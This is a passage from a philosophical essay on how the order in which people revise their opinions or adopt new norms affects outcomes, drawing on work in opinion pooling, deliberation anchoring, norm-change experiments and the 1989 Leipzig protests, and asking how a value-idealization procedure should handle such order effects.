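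Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* presents this as a problem for conciliationism, the view that you should move towards the opinions of people who are as likely to be right as you are. The order in which you get evidence should not affect what it is reasonable to believe once you have it all. Irene learns the same two opinions in either order, but the rule leads her to a different conclusion in each case.

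Gardiner considers several replies. A conciliationist could say that order sometimes matters, but then something about the case should explain why it matters here, and nothing obvious does. Another reply is that the evidence differs, because meeting someone at 1.0 is a bigger shock to a person at 0.2 than to a person at 0.4. A huge disagreement can be a reason to trust a neighbour less. But the rule is also sensitive to order when a person at 0.5 meets people at 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody would find those opinions shocking. A further reply is that Irene knows more after the first meeting, so the next neighbour is no longer her equal. She should then presumably give that neighbour less weight, but averaging with unequal weights is also sensitive to order.

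The most promising reply is that Irene should average all the opinions at once, which gives her 0.6. She can do this even if the meetings are years apart, by counting her current view once for every opinion that has gone into it. After meeting the neighbour at 0.6, she is at 0.4. When she then meets the neighbour at 1.0, she counts her own view twice and gets (0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0)/3 = 0.6. The other order gives the same answer.

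Gardiner objects that Irene would soon have too much to keep track of. If the neighbours have consulted people too, their views should count for more, unless they consulted the same people, in which case Irene would be counting those people twice. She would need to know who had talked to whom, and her own judgement might end up as a tiny part of her conclusion. This is a strong objection to the rule as advice for ordinary people. An idealized Irene with perfect memory and full information should be able to keep track, but she would still have the problem that other people's opinions might outweigh hers.

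Grace and Hugo avoided this problem when they worked out their joint endpoints in rounds, because each kept going back to their own isolated endpoint. Irene instead combines each new opinion with a view that already includes the earlier ones, so her starting view counts for less after every meeting.

### Averaging and new evidence

Averaging and learning from ordinary evidence can also give different results depending on which comes first, even if there is only one neighbour. *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* (Wilson 2009) gives an example in which two people know that a coin is either fair or biased to always land heads. One gives a probability of 0.8 that it is biased, and the other gives 0.2. If they compare views first, both move to 0.5, and when the coin then lands heads, both go up to 0.67. If they see the coin land heads first, they move to 0.89 and 0.33, which average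 to 0.61. If they had started at 0.99 and 0.01, comparing first would still have led to 0.67, but tossing first would have led to 0.51.

If they learn of the disagreement and the toss at the same moment, the averaging rule does not determine which they should deal with first. Wilson points out that this can be unavoidable. For instance, two people might find that they disagree about how many things they disagree about.

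Jehle and Fitelson (2009) reach a similar result in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* and also show that averaging can reverse an opinion two people share. In the village, their numbers could describe two people who both think the feast is less likely to be popular if it is expensive. After they average their probabilities, both think it is more likely to be popular if it is expensive, though neither has learned anything about what makes feasts popular. Jehle and Fitelson show that people can avoid conflict with Bayesian updating if they split the difference only approximately. But then they can't always agree exactly while moving by equal amounts, so the conciliationist has to decide which of these "equal weight" requires.

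These results refute averaging as an exact rule for rational belief, at least for anyone who accepts Bayesian updating, but they don't show that people should ignore those who disagree with them. Wilson rejects averaging as a model of deference but still thinks we should partly defer to others. The main target is Adam Elga's "equal weight view". Elga officially states it as a rule for conditionalizing on the fact that you disagree, and conditionalizing on the same two facts gives the same result in either order. His critics introduce averaging when they try to say what giving equal weight amounts to. Gardiner replies that if conciliation is just Bayesian updating, it isn't clear what conciliationism adds.

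It is also unclear how far the argument applies to idealized reflection about values. If Irene's number measures how much she wants the feast to end, her neighbours' numbers may not be evidence of anything, and she breaks no rule of evidence by letting the person she met last influence her most. But a designer would still have to explain why her considered wishes should depend on who she happened to meet last.

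### Combining opinions without order effects

Some ways of combining probabilities avoid at least part of the problem. When there are only two possibilities, these methods are easiest to describe using odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Seeing the coin land heads doubles the odds that it is biased, because heads is twice as likely if the coin is biased as if it is fair.

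For two people with equal weights, geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of their odds. Multiplicative pooling, in its simplest form, just multiplies the odds. The table extends Wilson's coin example to both rules and adds the case where only the person who started at 0.8 sees the toss before they combine their views.

| Rule | Combine, then both see heads | Both see heads, then combine | One sees heads, then combine |
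|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Multiplicative pooling | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Dietrich and List explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) why neither alternative works in every case. If everybody receives a piece of information, geometric pooling gives the same result whether they receive it before or after combining their views. Multiplicative pooling would count the same toss twice, which is why it gives 0.80. If only one person receives the information, geometric pooling dilutes it, because that person's view gets only half the weight. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pooling rules always give the same result whether one person learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

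The right rule therefore depends on whether people's opinions rest on the same evidence. If ten villagers oppose the feast because they read the same accounts, multiplying their odds would produce far too much confidence. If each had noticed a different harm, geometric pooling would lose most of what they knew. Most real groups are somewhere in between. Dietrich and List also point out that when the timing of information matters, someone who controls when people receive it can manipulate the result.

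Geometric pooling also leaves Irene's original problem unsolved. If she uses it on one neighbour at a time, the last neighbour still gets half the weight. Multiplication does solve it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose that someone with probability p who meets a peer with probability q should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

which amounts to multiplying their odds. If Irene starts at 0.2 and meets people at 0.6 and 0.9, she ends at 0.77 in either order. But if one neighbour is completely certain, as in her original case, she becomes completely certain too. The rule also makes people who agree more confident, so that two people at 0.8 both move to 0.94. That is sensible if they have separate evidence, as Easwaran and colleagues generally assume.

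Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule only as a shortcut. They think the correct response is to conditionalize on your neighbours' opinions, but this requires a prior view of how likely each neighbour would be to hold each possible opinion if the claim were true, and if it were false. Real people don't have such views, but ideal reasoners could, and then the order in which they learned a given set of opinions wouldn't affect their final views. If the neighbours had been listening to one another, though, their opinions could still depend on the order in which they did so.

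### Who speaks first in a discussion

The neighbour Irene met last influenced her most, but in a discussion where everyone is listening, the first speaker can have the most influence. Suppose three villagers at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 take turns stating their current views, and the other two move halfway towards each view they hear. If the villager at 0.2 speaks first, the one at 0.6 moves to 0.4 before speaking, and the one at 1.0 moves to 0.6. If they keep taking turns in the same order, all three approach 0.43. In the reverse order, they approach 0.77.

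In this example, the final consensus gives 4/7 of the weight to the first speaker's original view, 2/7 to the second's and 1/7 to the third's. Only the first speaker in the discussion announces an original view, and everyone else announces a mixture that already contains it. Irene's neighbours, by contrast, kept their views unchanged until she met them, so the last one had not absorbed the earlier one's opinion.

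Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, found that the order of speakers affects the consensus when people exchange probabilities. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, tested whether order also matters when people exchange preferences. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 people, each starting with a random ranking of three options, which in the village could be a full feast, a modest meal and nothing. Everyone announced their ranking once per round, in a fixed order. After each announcement, the listeners moved to the ranking that best balanced closeness to their own and to the speaker's. How far they moved depended on the speaker's influence, a random number from 0 to 1 that was the same for all listeners. Most discussions settled within about three rounds, and majority votes on each pair of options then determined the group's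 ranking.

On average, speaking first brought the group's final ranking closer to a person's original ranking by 21.7% of the greatest possible distance, while being the most influential person brought it closer by only 2.4%. Influence mattered more than speaking first only in very small groups. In groups of three, the most influential person's original ranking was the closest to the group's, or tied for closest, 64% of the time, compared with 54% for the first speaker. In groups of seven, the first speaker had the advantage.

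The benefit of speaking early roughly halved at each of the first few places, much as the weights do in the example with three villagers. In groups of 51, speaking first rather than last gave an advantage of 21.7 percentage points, speaking second 10.5, third 4.8 and fourth 1.5, and after that position made no difference.

Several things could weaken the effect:

- **An unpersuasive first speaker.** The effect depended heavily on the first speaker's influence. It was about 47 points for someone with the maximum influence, while someone with none did slightly worse by speaking first.
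- **Stubborn listeners.** When everyone gave their own ranking at least as much weight as the speaker's, the effect fell from 21.7 points to 4.7. That was still five times the effect of being the most influential person.
- **Existing agreement.** The effect was slightly smaller in groups whose members had similar rankings to begin with, but the difference was less than half a point for a typical increase in similarity.
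- **Small groups or patience.** Rafiee Rad and colleagues suspect that splitting people into small groups, as deliberative polls do, would dilute each first speaker's influence on the whole. They also expect the effect to shrink if people wait longer before changing their minds. They did not simulate either idea.

Rafiee Rad and colleagues doubt that choosing a new speaking order in every round would help much, because by the second round everyone has already moved towards the original first speaker's view. They also doubt that giving reasons would remove the effect, since the reasons people hear first might influence them more. The second doubt seems less certain, because a good reason can be just as good when someone hears it last, and people who remember all the reasons can reconsider them together.

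They conclude that this advantage of early speakers, which they call anchoring, can occur even among fully rational people. But the participants in their model are rational only in a narrow sense. Each moves only as far toward the speaker's ranking as the weight they give the speaker requires, and the model includes no test of whether that weight is reasonable. Participants also treat each announcement as independent of earlier ones. An ideal reasoner would realize that the second speaker's ranking already reflected the first speaker's, and would avoid counting the first speaker twice. So if people listen in order to learn, and can work out what each person originally thought, ideal reasoning should remove the anchoring. If they only want to be closer to whoever is speaking, ideal reasoning has no mistake to correct.

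A designer could avoid anchoring by having everyone hear all the original rankings before changing their own. Rafiee Rad and colleagues consider this too idealized, because real people have limited memories and can't help being influenced as they listen. But idealized reflection is already unrealistic in similar ways, since we imagine people with unlimited time and self-knowledge.

### Ignoring people who are too far away

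In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to those whose opinions are close enough to their own. Fortunato, in *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, studied a version in which opinions range from 0 to 1, and a person who updates takes the average opinion of all their contacts whose opinions are within ε of their own. Updating people in a random order instead of a fixed one generally did not affect how many different opinions survived, but it did affect the chance of consensus in a star network, where one central person is in contact with everybody and the others only with that person.

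To see why, imagine a village where everyone listens only to the priest, and the priest listens to everyone. Suppose ε is 0.7, the priest is at 0.1, and the villagers are evenly spread from 0 to 1. If the priest updates first, he averages the opinions from 0 to 0.8 and moves to 0.4. Everyone is now within 0.7 of him, so they all adopt his view. If the villagers update first, those at or below 0.8 adopt the priest's original view of 0.1. Everyone within 0.7 of the priest then already agrees with him, so he stays at 0.1, and the fifth of the village above 0.8 permanently keep their original views.

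Fortunato calculates that when the central person updates first, a large group reaches consensus with probability 6ε − 3 if ε is between 1/2 and 2/3, and always reaches it if ε is larger. If ε is 0.6, the probability is 60%. When people update in a random order, consensus becomes certain only as ε approaches 1.

Ideal reasoners would avoid some of this. They would not dismiss an opinion merely because it was far from their own, and the priest would know that most of his followers' opinions were copies. But a very large disagreement can be a good reason to doubt someone's judgement, as in Irene's case. And someone who wants to share the values of people like themselves, and has no wish to share anyone else's, could behave like these villagers without making any error.

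### Ideas that drop out of public talk

Kuran describes a slower way for order to change private attitudes, through what people never hear. According to a Living Economics summary of his work, he holds that public opinion can gradually reshape private opinion. If people who voice an idea seem immoral or uncivil, others stop voicing it, and what was "unthinkable" may in time become "unthought". Someone who has never heard anyone say that women should be as well educated as men may never consider it. People also become more aware of the advantages of whatever the public favours and less aware of its disadvantages.

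This could make the effects of a chance difference in timing permanent. Suppose two villages both start out like the five households, but A reflects first in one and B reflects first in the other. Thirty years later, children in the village that gave up the feast might never have heard anyone defend it. Children in the other village might know A's family only as the people who would not feed the mourners. If the children then reflected, the two groups would start with different attitudes and different ideas of what there was to decide, even though their parents had started out identical.

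It is hard to say how often this happens. The revolutions Kuran studied and the young men in Riyadh suggest that an idea can survive even when people don't know how common it is, perhaps because they still discuss it with friends and family. The process is also difficult to measure, because a secret ballot can reveal opinions that people hide but can't distinguish someone who has rejected an idea from someone who has never thought of it.

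Idealization would bring the missing ideas back if it let people consider every argument, but might not if it only gave them more time. Even with every argument available, the children might judge the arguments by values they had acquired while one side was silent. As with Street's eccentrics, more information might not change those values. So even if ideal reasoners recovered every idea their village had forgotten, what they cared about could still depend on who had reflected first.

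## Evidence on who changes first in real groups

To show that order matters in practice, a study would have to bring the same people to the same new views in different orders and compare the results. Researchers have more often varied how many people are willing to change, how much they gain by conforming, or what they know about one another. These studies still show how much of the outcome those other factors can explain.

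### A norm that outlived its supporters

Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, created a small norm in the laboratory and then changed people's private preferences. They put 288 students at the University of California, Irvine, into 24 groups of 12. In each of 20 periods, every student learned privately whether they were an "X-type" or a "Y-type", then chose X or Y. Each student earned a base sum multiplied by the share of the group that made the same choice. The base sum was $9 for choosing their own type. For choosing the other option, it was $3 in half the groups and $6.43 in the rest, so conforming cost less in the latter groups.

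All students began as X-types and changed to Y-types one at a time, never changing back. In half of the groups, exactly one student changed each period, so all 12 had changed by the thirteenth period. In the others, there was a 75% chance of one change each period. Students knew these rules and saw how many people had chosen X and Y, but not who had privately changed.

The payments imply a threshold for each student. If m others choose Y, a Y-type in a $3 group earns 9(m + 1)/12 dollars by joining them and 3(12 − m)/12 by choosing X. Joining pays more once m is at least 3. The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

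| Payment for going against one's type | Others needed before the private change | Others needed after it |
|---|---|---|
| $3 (low pressure) | 9 | 3 |
| $6.43 (high pressure) | 7 | 5 |

Private change lowered every threshold, but none to 0. If the students had followed these thresholds exactly, nobody would have chosen Y. The first person to do so would have earned 75 cents for the period instead of $3 or $6.43.

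Of the 24 groups, 22 ended up choosing Y. Some students tried it before enough others had, and a few of them soon went back to X. As more of the group privately changed, fewer others had to join for such an attempt to succeed, and once a few people had moved together, the rest had a reason to follow. This plausibly explains why the old norm ended, but Duffy and Lafky did not set out to explain how individual students chose.

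The students played the 20-period game twice. The table gives average timings from the second game, leaving out the two groups that never changed.

| Group | Periods until a quarter chose Y | Further periods until everyone did |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, one change per period | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| High pressure, one change per period | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Low pressure, random changes | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| High pressure, random changes | 9.6 | 2.4 |

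With one change per period and low pressure, a quarter of the group openly chose Y when about half privately preferred it. Under high pressure, a quarter openly chose Y only after between eight and nine of the 12 members had privately changed, but then the norm collapsed almost at once. Low- and high-pressure groups finished at nearly the same time, after about 10 periods with steady changes and 12 with random ones. Higher pressure delayed the start of the transition and shortened it, at least in groups that had one.

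The two exceptions were both high-pressure groups, and they almost always chose X throughout both games. In one of them, one student's preference changed each period, so from the thirteenth period on everyone could work out that the whole group preferred Y. They still chose X until the end, so this was not pluralistic ignorance. In the groups with random changes, uncertainty about the others' preferences also made no detectable difference once Duffy and Lafky compared groups with the same number of private changes.

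Payments and the number of Y-types do not fully explain when groups change. In the second game, the six high-pressure groups with steady changes had identical payments and the same number of Y-types in every period. A quarter of the group had moved after seven periods in two of them, and after eight, nine and twelve periods in three others, while the sixth never moved. The difference could be due to the students' temperaments, to luck, or to which students changed first.

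The second game is a weak test of that last possibility. The same 12 students played together again, but the computer drew a new order for their private changes. Behaviour was much the same on average, and the same two groups stayed at X. The clearest difference was in the high-pressure groups with random changes, where the share of Y choices rose from 22% to 40%. The new order is only one of several possible explanations, because the students had already played once and the private changes also happened to finish earlier.

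Students also changed publicly in a different order than they changed privately, so an observer who saw only their public choices would have learned little about who had changed their mind first. Those who became Y-types early tended to wait before choosing Y, while those who became Y-types late often chose Y before they preferred it. Under low pressure, a student's own private change raised the chance of switching to Y in that period by 22 percentage points with steady changes and 33 with random ones. Under high pressure, the increases were only 12 and 6 points, respectively.

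### Having leaders and having followers

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) tried to predict when a group would abandon its norm. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, the computer paired group members at random, and each member chose blue or green. Everyone preferred blue at first, but over time each person's preference switched permanently to green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for the one who chose the rarer colour.

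In their model, someone who has come to prefer green will choose it once the share of others who have done so reaches

f = 1/2 − (1 + γ)b/2p

where b is the benefit of choosing her preferred colour, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which she thinks her own choice will bring the change forward. Someone who expects to have no influence has a γ of 0. Andreoni and colleagues call her value of f the tipping threshold, because once that share has moved, even people with no hope of leading anyone want to follow.

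A person will go first if f is 0 or less, which means that γ, the number of rounds by which she expects to bring the change forward, is at least p/b − 1. When the tipping threshold is 43%, b/p is 0.14, so γ must be at least about six. When the threshold is 30%, one and a half rounds are enough. Two people who want the change equally can therefore differ in their willingness to start it because one expects to speed it up more.

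There were six groups in each condition.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Participants chose the penalty | about 40% | 1 |
| Reward for successful early movers | 43% | 3 |
| Poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
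| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 |

The model correctly predicted the result for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. This is less impressive because Andreoni and colleagues estimated some of the model's parameters from the same experiment, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and tested it on the rest.

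The reward condition is the most relevant to who changes first. The reward went to the four people in each group who had chosen the eventual winning colour for longest. All six groups then had early movers, but only three groups changed. None of the six baseline groups did, but if three of those 12 groups had been going to change anyway, chance alone would have put all three in the rewarded condition about one time in 11. The poll gave nobody a special reason to lead, and five of the six groups changed. As with the chart in Riyadh, everyone learned about the others at the same time. In *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the experiment, Efferson (2021) points out that the reward motivated people who were already inclined to change and did nothing to motivate the more reluctant people who had to follow.

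The people who did go first were more willing to take risks and less fond of conformity than the rest, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. Two groups with the same colour preferences could therefore behave differently because one had more people with this temperament. This is still a difference in who is in the group, even though it shows up in who moves first.

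Early attempts may also have made change harder. When participants chose the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, and were especially likely to do so after a costly mismatch. A higher penalty raises thresholds, so an attempt made too early could have left a group less ready for the next one. The experiment did not vary the timing of attempts, so it does not show whether the same attempts would have succeeded later.

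### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) chose in advance who would change first. They recruited 194 people online and put them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Both gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if not. Each group soon settled on one name. People working for the researchers then began using a different name and never gave it up.

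In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with at least 25%, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority with one more confederate succeeded and the other failed.

These results concern the size of the minority, not the order in which its members joined. Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that all of the confederates switched to the new name simultaneously. Their model gives little reason to think a staggered start would have changed the eventual result, because it assumes that people use whichever name they have met most often in about their last dozen encounters. If the confederates had joined one by one and stayed, the same number would eventually have been using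 the new name together, and the encounters from before then would have dropped out of everyone else's memory.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not a general law. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10% could succeed if everybody else liked the new convention twice as much as the old one. People who liked the old one better were harder to convert. In the experiment, nobody had a reason to care which name won, so it is a poor model of a funeral custom that some families think they owe to the dead.

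### Persuading the willing or the resistant

Most campaigns against a harmful custom can reach only part of a population, so organizers have to choose whom to persuade. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) model campaigns against female genital cutting and compare three targets: the people most open to giving up the practice, the people most resistant, and a random sample. Everyone who is persuaded abandons the practice unconditionally, so their threshold falls to 0. Efferson and colleagues then count how many others follow.

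An invented village of ten households illustrates their central result. The households' thresholds for refusing the feast are 1, 2, 3 and so on to 10. Nobody refuses at first, and the household with a threshold of 10 would never refuse unless converted, since it has only nine neighbours. Suppose a campaign can convert one household. If it converts the one with a threshold of 1, nobody follows, because the next household needs to see two refusals. If it converts the one with a threshold of 5, the four households with lower thresholds join in turn, and the cascade stops at five refusals. If it converts the one with a threshold of 10, all ten end up refusing. In this village, the final number of refusals always equals the old threshold of the converted household.

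Efferson and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a campaign convinces everyone it approaches, targeting people at random leads at least as many others to follow as targeting the most willing, and targeting the most resistant leads at least as many to follow as targeting at random. Unlike resistant people, willing people might have joined later without being approached.

Resistant people are also harder to convince. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 communities in Sudan, in which the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. Suppose the campaign in the village always convinces the household with a threshold of 1, but its chance of success falls by 10 percentage points with each step up in threshold, to 10% for the last household. The expected number of households that refuse cutting is then 1 if the campaign approaches the household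 with the lowest or highest threshold, and 3 if it approaches one in the middle. In the models, too, targeting resistant people loses most of its advantage when they respond less. When people also associate mainly with those who share their views, targeting a random sample generally works best, because it convinces some people in every circle.

The choice of target often mattered much less than how people felt beforehand. When most people were already open to change, many followed whoever changed first, and when most were resistant, few followed anybody. The choice of target made a large difference only when the population was fairly evenly balanced. So it can matter a great deal which people change, but the models don't test whether order matters, because they vary who is converted. A test of order would convert the same people at different times.

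The same is true of the direction of change. In the experiments with X and Y, with colours and with names, the researchers moved people only towards the new option. As proved earlier, when thresholds can only fall, the order of the changes doesn't affect where people who follow their thresholds end up. These experiments therefore leave out the mixed changes that are most likely to make order matter. Duffy and Lafky suggest an experiment in which some people's preferences go back and forth, which would begin to test such changes.

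Efferson and colleagues model two groups that each want to differ from the other. If one group gives up a practice, members of the other may hold on to it more firmly. Their historical example is the Meru district of Kenya, where a council of local men banned female genital cutting in 1956. Many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial government. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. The reaction might have been milder if a different group had rejected the practice first, but a single case cannot establish that who went first made a difference.

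### Leipzig in 1989

Kuran recommended looking to history for evidence of hidden preferences, but warned that "natural experiments are seldom precise enough" (quoted in Duffy and Lafky). The East German revolution, which he analysed in *Now Out of Never* (1991), illustrates both points.

In September 1989, people began to demonstrate in Leipzig after the Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. Some wanted permission to leave East Germany, while others wanted to stay and reform it. Several thousand marched on 25 September. On 9 October, about 70,000 marched, although many feared that the security forces would shoot, as the Chinese army had in Beijing that June. The security forces held back. More than 100,000 people came the following Monday, and two days later Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, resigned. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

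Kuran explains this with thresholds. Many East Germans had hidden their dislike of the regime for years. During 1989, several events made opposition seem less dangerous or more worthwhile. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made clear he would not send troops to save allied governments, and Hungary opened its border with Austria, which let thousands of East Germans escape to the West. Once some people had marched safely, more and more joined in a cascade. In a survey a few months after the Wall opened, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected it.

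The political scientist Susanne Lohmann gave a different account in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which follows the Monday demonstrations until 1991. She argues that each person had only their own experience of the regime to go on, so an unexpectedly large crowd was evidence that many others had found it just as bad. The evidence was better if the crowd included people with moderate views, since committed opponents would have protested against almost any version of the regime. As people learned more from each march, support for the regime fell.

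The two accounts have different implications for the order in which people change. In Kuran's account, a march mainly makes it safer for people to show what they already think, while in Lohmann's it also changes what they think, as in the informational cascades among the five households. If only committed dissidents had marched that autumn, moderate East Germans might have concluded that the discontent was confined to a fringe. Both processes could have operated at once, and crowd sizes make it hard to tell them apart because either one would make a large march lead to a larger one.

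It is also hard to say whether a different order would have produced a different result. The people who marched in Leipzig in September 1989 chose to, and were presumably braver, angrier or more desperate to leave than those who came in late October. We cannot tell how much of the revolution was due to their going first and how much to the country having so many people like them. To separate the two, we would need to rerun that autumn with the same residents but have some of the October marchers go first.

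Outside events can also shift people's thresholds for joining a protest. If the security forces in Leipzig had opened fire on 9 October, some people would probably have become too frightened to march and others too angry to stay at home. With thresholds moving in both directions, the order of events could well have mattered, and a massacre before the large marches might have had a very different effect from one after them. This is a reason to suspect order dependence in Leipzig, but it rests on the model rather than on observation.

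It is hard to establish even who went first in East Germany. More than ten thousand people demonstrated in the smaller town of Plauen on 7 October 1989, two days before the decisive march in Leipzig. Comparisons between countries are difficult too. Poland's opposition came to power before East Germany's regime fell, but Poland had Solidarity, a mass trade union movement with no East German equivalent. East Germans had also watched events in Poland, so the two countries were not independent trials.

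### Evidence from the field

Unlike historical events, field experiments can repeat a change in many places. Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) surveys research in developing countries on efforts to change norms through methods including schooling, information campaigns, mass media and programmes to empower women. The survey groups these efforts by whether they target people's own values, their material payoffs or their social interactions, which include false beliefs about others and failures to coordinate. These categories describe what changes, and an intervention can succeed in any of these ways without showing whether the same changes would have worked in a different order.

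Researchers could test the effect of order directly by finding a custom on which new information makes some households readier to change and others more reluctant. They could then give the information to every household in many similar villages, choosing at random which kind of household in each village hears it first. If the two groups of villages still differed after everyone had heard the information and had time to respond, order would be the likely cause. Villages where the information moved everyone the same way could serve as a check, because the threshold model predicts no lasting difference there.

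Laboratory results on the persistence of old norms are better established. Duffy and Lafky describe an independent experiment by David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy, who also found that groups could stay with a norm that no longer suited them. This was more common when people were unsure of one another's preferences and gained more by conforming. Duffy and Lafky did not find that uncertainty had this effect, perhaps because their participants knew how preferences were changing. It seems safe to conclude that public stances can lag behind private attitudes, but it is less clear how much not knowing others' preferences adds to the delay.

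### Would ideal reflection remove the pressure?

One objection is that all this evidence concerns people under social pressure, whereas someone who had become more the person they wished to be might not care about fitting in. If so, the students who stayed with X and the East Germans who stayed at home reveal little about what anyone would want after ideal reflection.

The objection is right about some of the pressure to conform. Participants who could choose the penalty for a mismatch set it high enough to trap themselves, and with more thought they might have lowered it. Fear of looking odd could also fade. If reflection is only imagined, nobody has to join a march facing armed police to learn what their neighbours think.

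However, people sometimes wait for others because they need to coordinate, not because they are timid. When a practice is valuable partly because people share it, wiser people have as much reason to coordinate as anyone else. Efferson gives the example of Sweden, which changed from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. All traffic had to stop at 4:50 in the morning, move slowly to the other side, and set off again at 5:00. A driver who had concluded after years of reflection that the right was better would still have been foolish to switch a day early.

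Acting alone can also harm people whom the reflecting person cares about. In the communities that Efferson and colleagues describe, parents may fear that an uncut daughter will be unable to marry. Parents who came to see cutting as wrong might refuse it whatever the consequences, but they would still have to consider her prospects, and becoming kinder would make them care about those more. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes more generally that people who change early often suffer for it, even when others share their reasons to change. In the village, a family that refused the feast alone might lose its neighbours' help at the next harvest, and greater self-knowledge would not replace that help.

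A procedure that counted only private attitudes could ignore many of these reasons, but it would misreport the many considered wishes that depend on what other people do. For example, a driver may sincerely want to drive on whichever side everyone else does, and a family may want to end the feast only if the other families will too.

If everyone wanted the same change, well-informed people who could talk to each other should be able to make it together, as the Swedes did. The students who all preferred Y but kept choosing X might have needed only a few minutes' conversation to switch. Coordination is harder when reflection leaves people divided. Suppose Duffy and Lafky had stopped changing students' preferences in a low-pressure group when six preferred X and six preferred Y. The group would then have had three stable outcomes: everyone choosing X, everyone choosing Y, and everyone choosing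 the option they preferred. Either unanimous choice would have paid the group a total of $72 a period, compared with $54 if they split. If the payments represented the real advantages of a shared custom, further reflection would not remove those advantages, and the six on each side would still disagree about which custom to share.

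## How an idealization procedure could treat order

A designer who finds that order matters must either choose an answer or accept that there isn't one. The table compares five procedures a designer might use, with the five households from the threshold example as a test case. Reflection lowers A's threshold for refusing the feast from 1 to 0 and raises B's from 1 to 3, while C, D and E stay at 2, 3 and 4. The village can then settle with either A refusing alone or all five refusing.

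| Procedure | Result for the five households |
|---|---|
| Revise everyone at once | Only A refuses |
| Follow the order in which people would probably have reflected | Either result, depending on timing |
| Run every order and keep only what they all share | A refuses, and the rest is unsettled |
| List the resting points and ask people which they would prefer on reflection | Thresholds alone do not say |
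| Leave the matter open where orders disagree | A refuses, and the other four decide later |

### Avoiding a choice of order

Revising everyone at once favours the existing custom, though it seems fair because nobody gains an advantage by reflecting early. If A and B have both changed while everyone still gives feasts, A refuses and nobody follows. But if all five had been refusing at the start, the same final thresholds would have kept them all refusing. When a group starts out unanimous, and more support never makes anyone less willing, this procedure always leads to the resting point closest to where the group began. There may be good reasons to favour existing customs, but the procedure does not include any.

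A designer could instead predict the order in which people would have reflected if left to themselves. This fits Yudkowsky's wish for an extrapolation that resembles real life, but the prediction may have to be very precise. Suppose A and B are equally likely to reflect first, A refuses as soon as it has reflected, and the other delays are random and exponentially distributed. If B takes ten times as long to reflect, on average, as a household takes to respond to its neighbours, all five households end up refusing about 40% of the time. If reflecting and responding take equally long, the figure is 12.5%. If A reflects three times as fast as B in the first case, it rises to 61%. A procedure that reported only the more likely result could therefore change its answer because A had more free time than B.

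Running every order avoids this, and the two calculations described earlier are enough to cover all 120. A refuses in every order, so the procedure can report A's support with confidence. It can't conclude that the other four want to keep the feast, because in some orders they all refuse. B, C, D and E also end up on the same side as one another in every order, which a list of individual stances would not show.

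The results common to all orders may not form a stable pattern. Suppose Grace and Hugo would each refuse the feast only if the other didn't. Whoever acts first refuses and the other doesn't, so no refusal occurs in both orders. A procedure that kept only the shared refusals would therefore keep none, but if neither person were refusing, both would want to start.

The designer still has to decide what to do about the unsettled part. Yudkowsky advises that a young AI facing too much unpredictability or self-contradiction should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. In the village, people keep dying while the matter is open, and each family has to give a feast or not. The existing custom continues by default, much as it does when everyone revises at once, except that the village can still change its mind later. Preserving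 that possibility might require active steps, such as preventing permanent oaths at the temple, even when a household sincerely wanted to swear one.

### What thresholds leave out

Asking people to choose among the resting points takes into account how much they like each outcome. The other procedures ignore this, and response rules don't contain it. For example, E will refuse only if four others do. It might badly want the feasts to end but be afraid to act without company, or it might hardly care and follow the crowd.

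Both are possible with the same threshold. Suppose that when k other households refuse, E gets k − 3.5 points more from refusing than from giving feasts. Refusing is half a point worse if three others refuse and half a point better if four do, so E's threshold is 4. Now suppose each other household's refusal is also worth v points to E, whatever E does. This adds the same amount to both of E's options, so it doesn't change the threshold. But E's total is v points if only A refuses and 4v + 0.5 if all five households do.

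| What E is like | v | Only A refuses | All five refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the feasts to end but fears acting alone | 2 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Cares little either way | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Values the feasts but hates to stand out | −2 | −2 | −7.5 |

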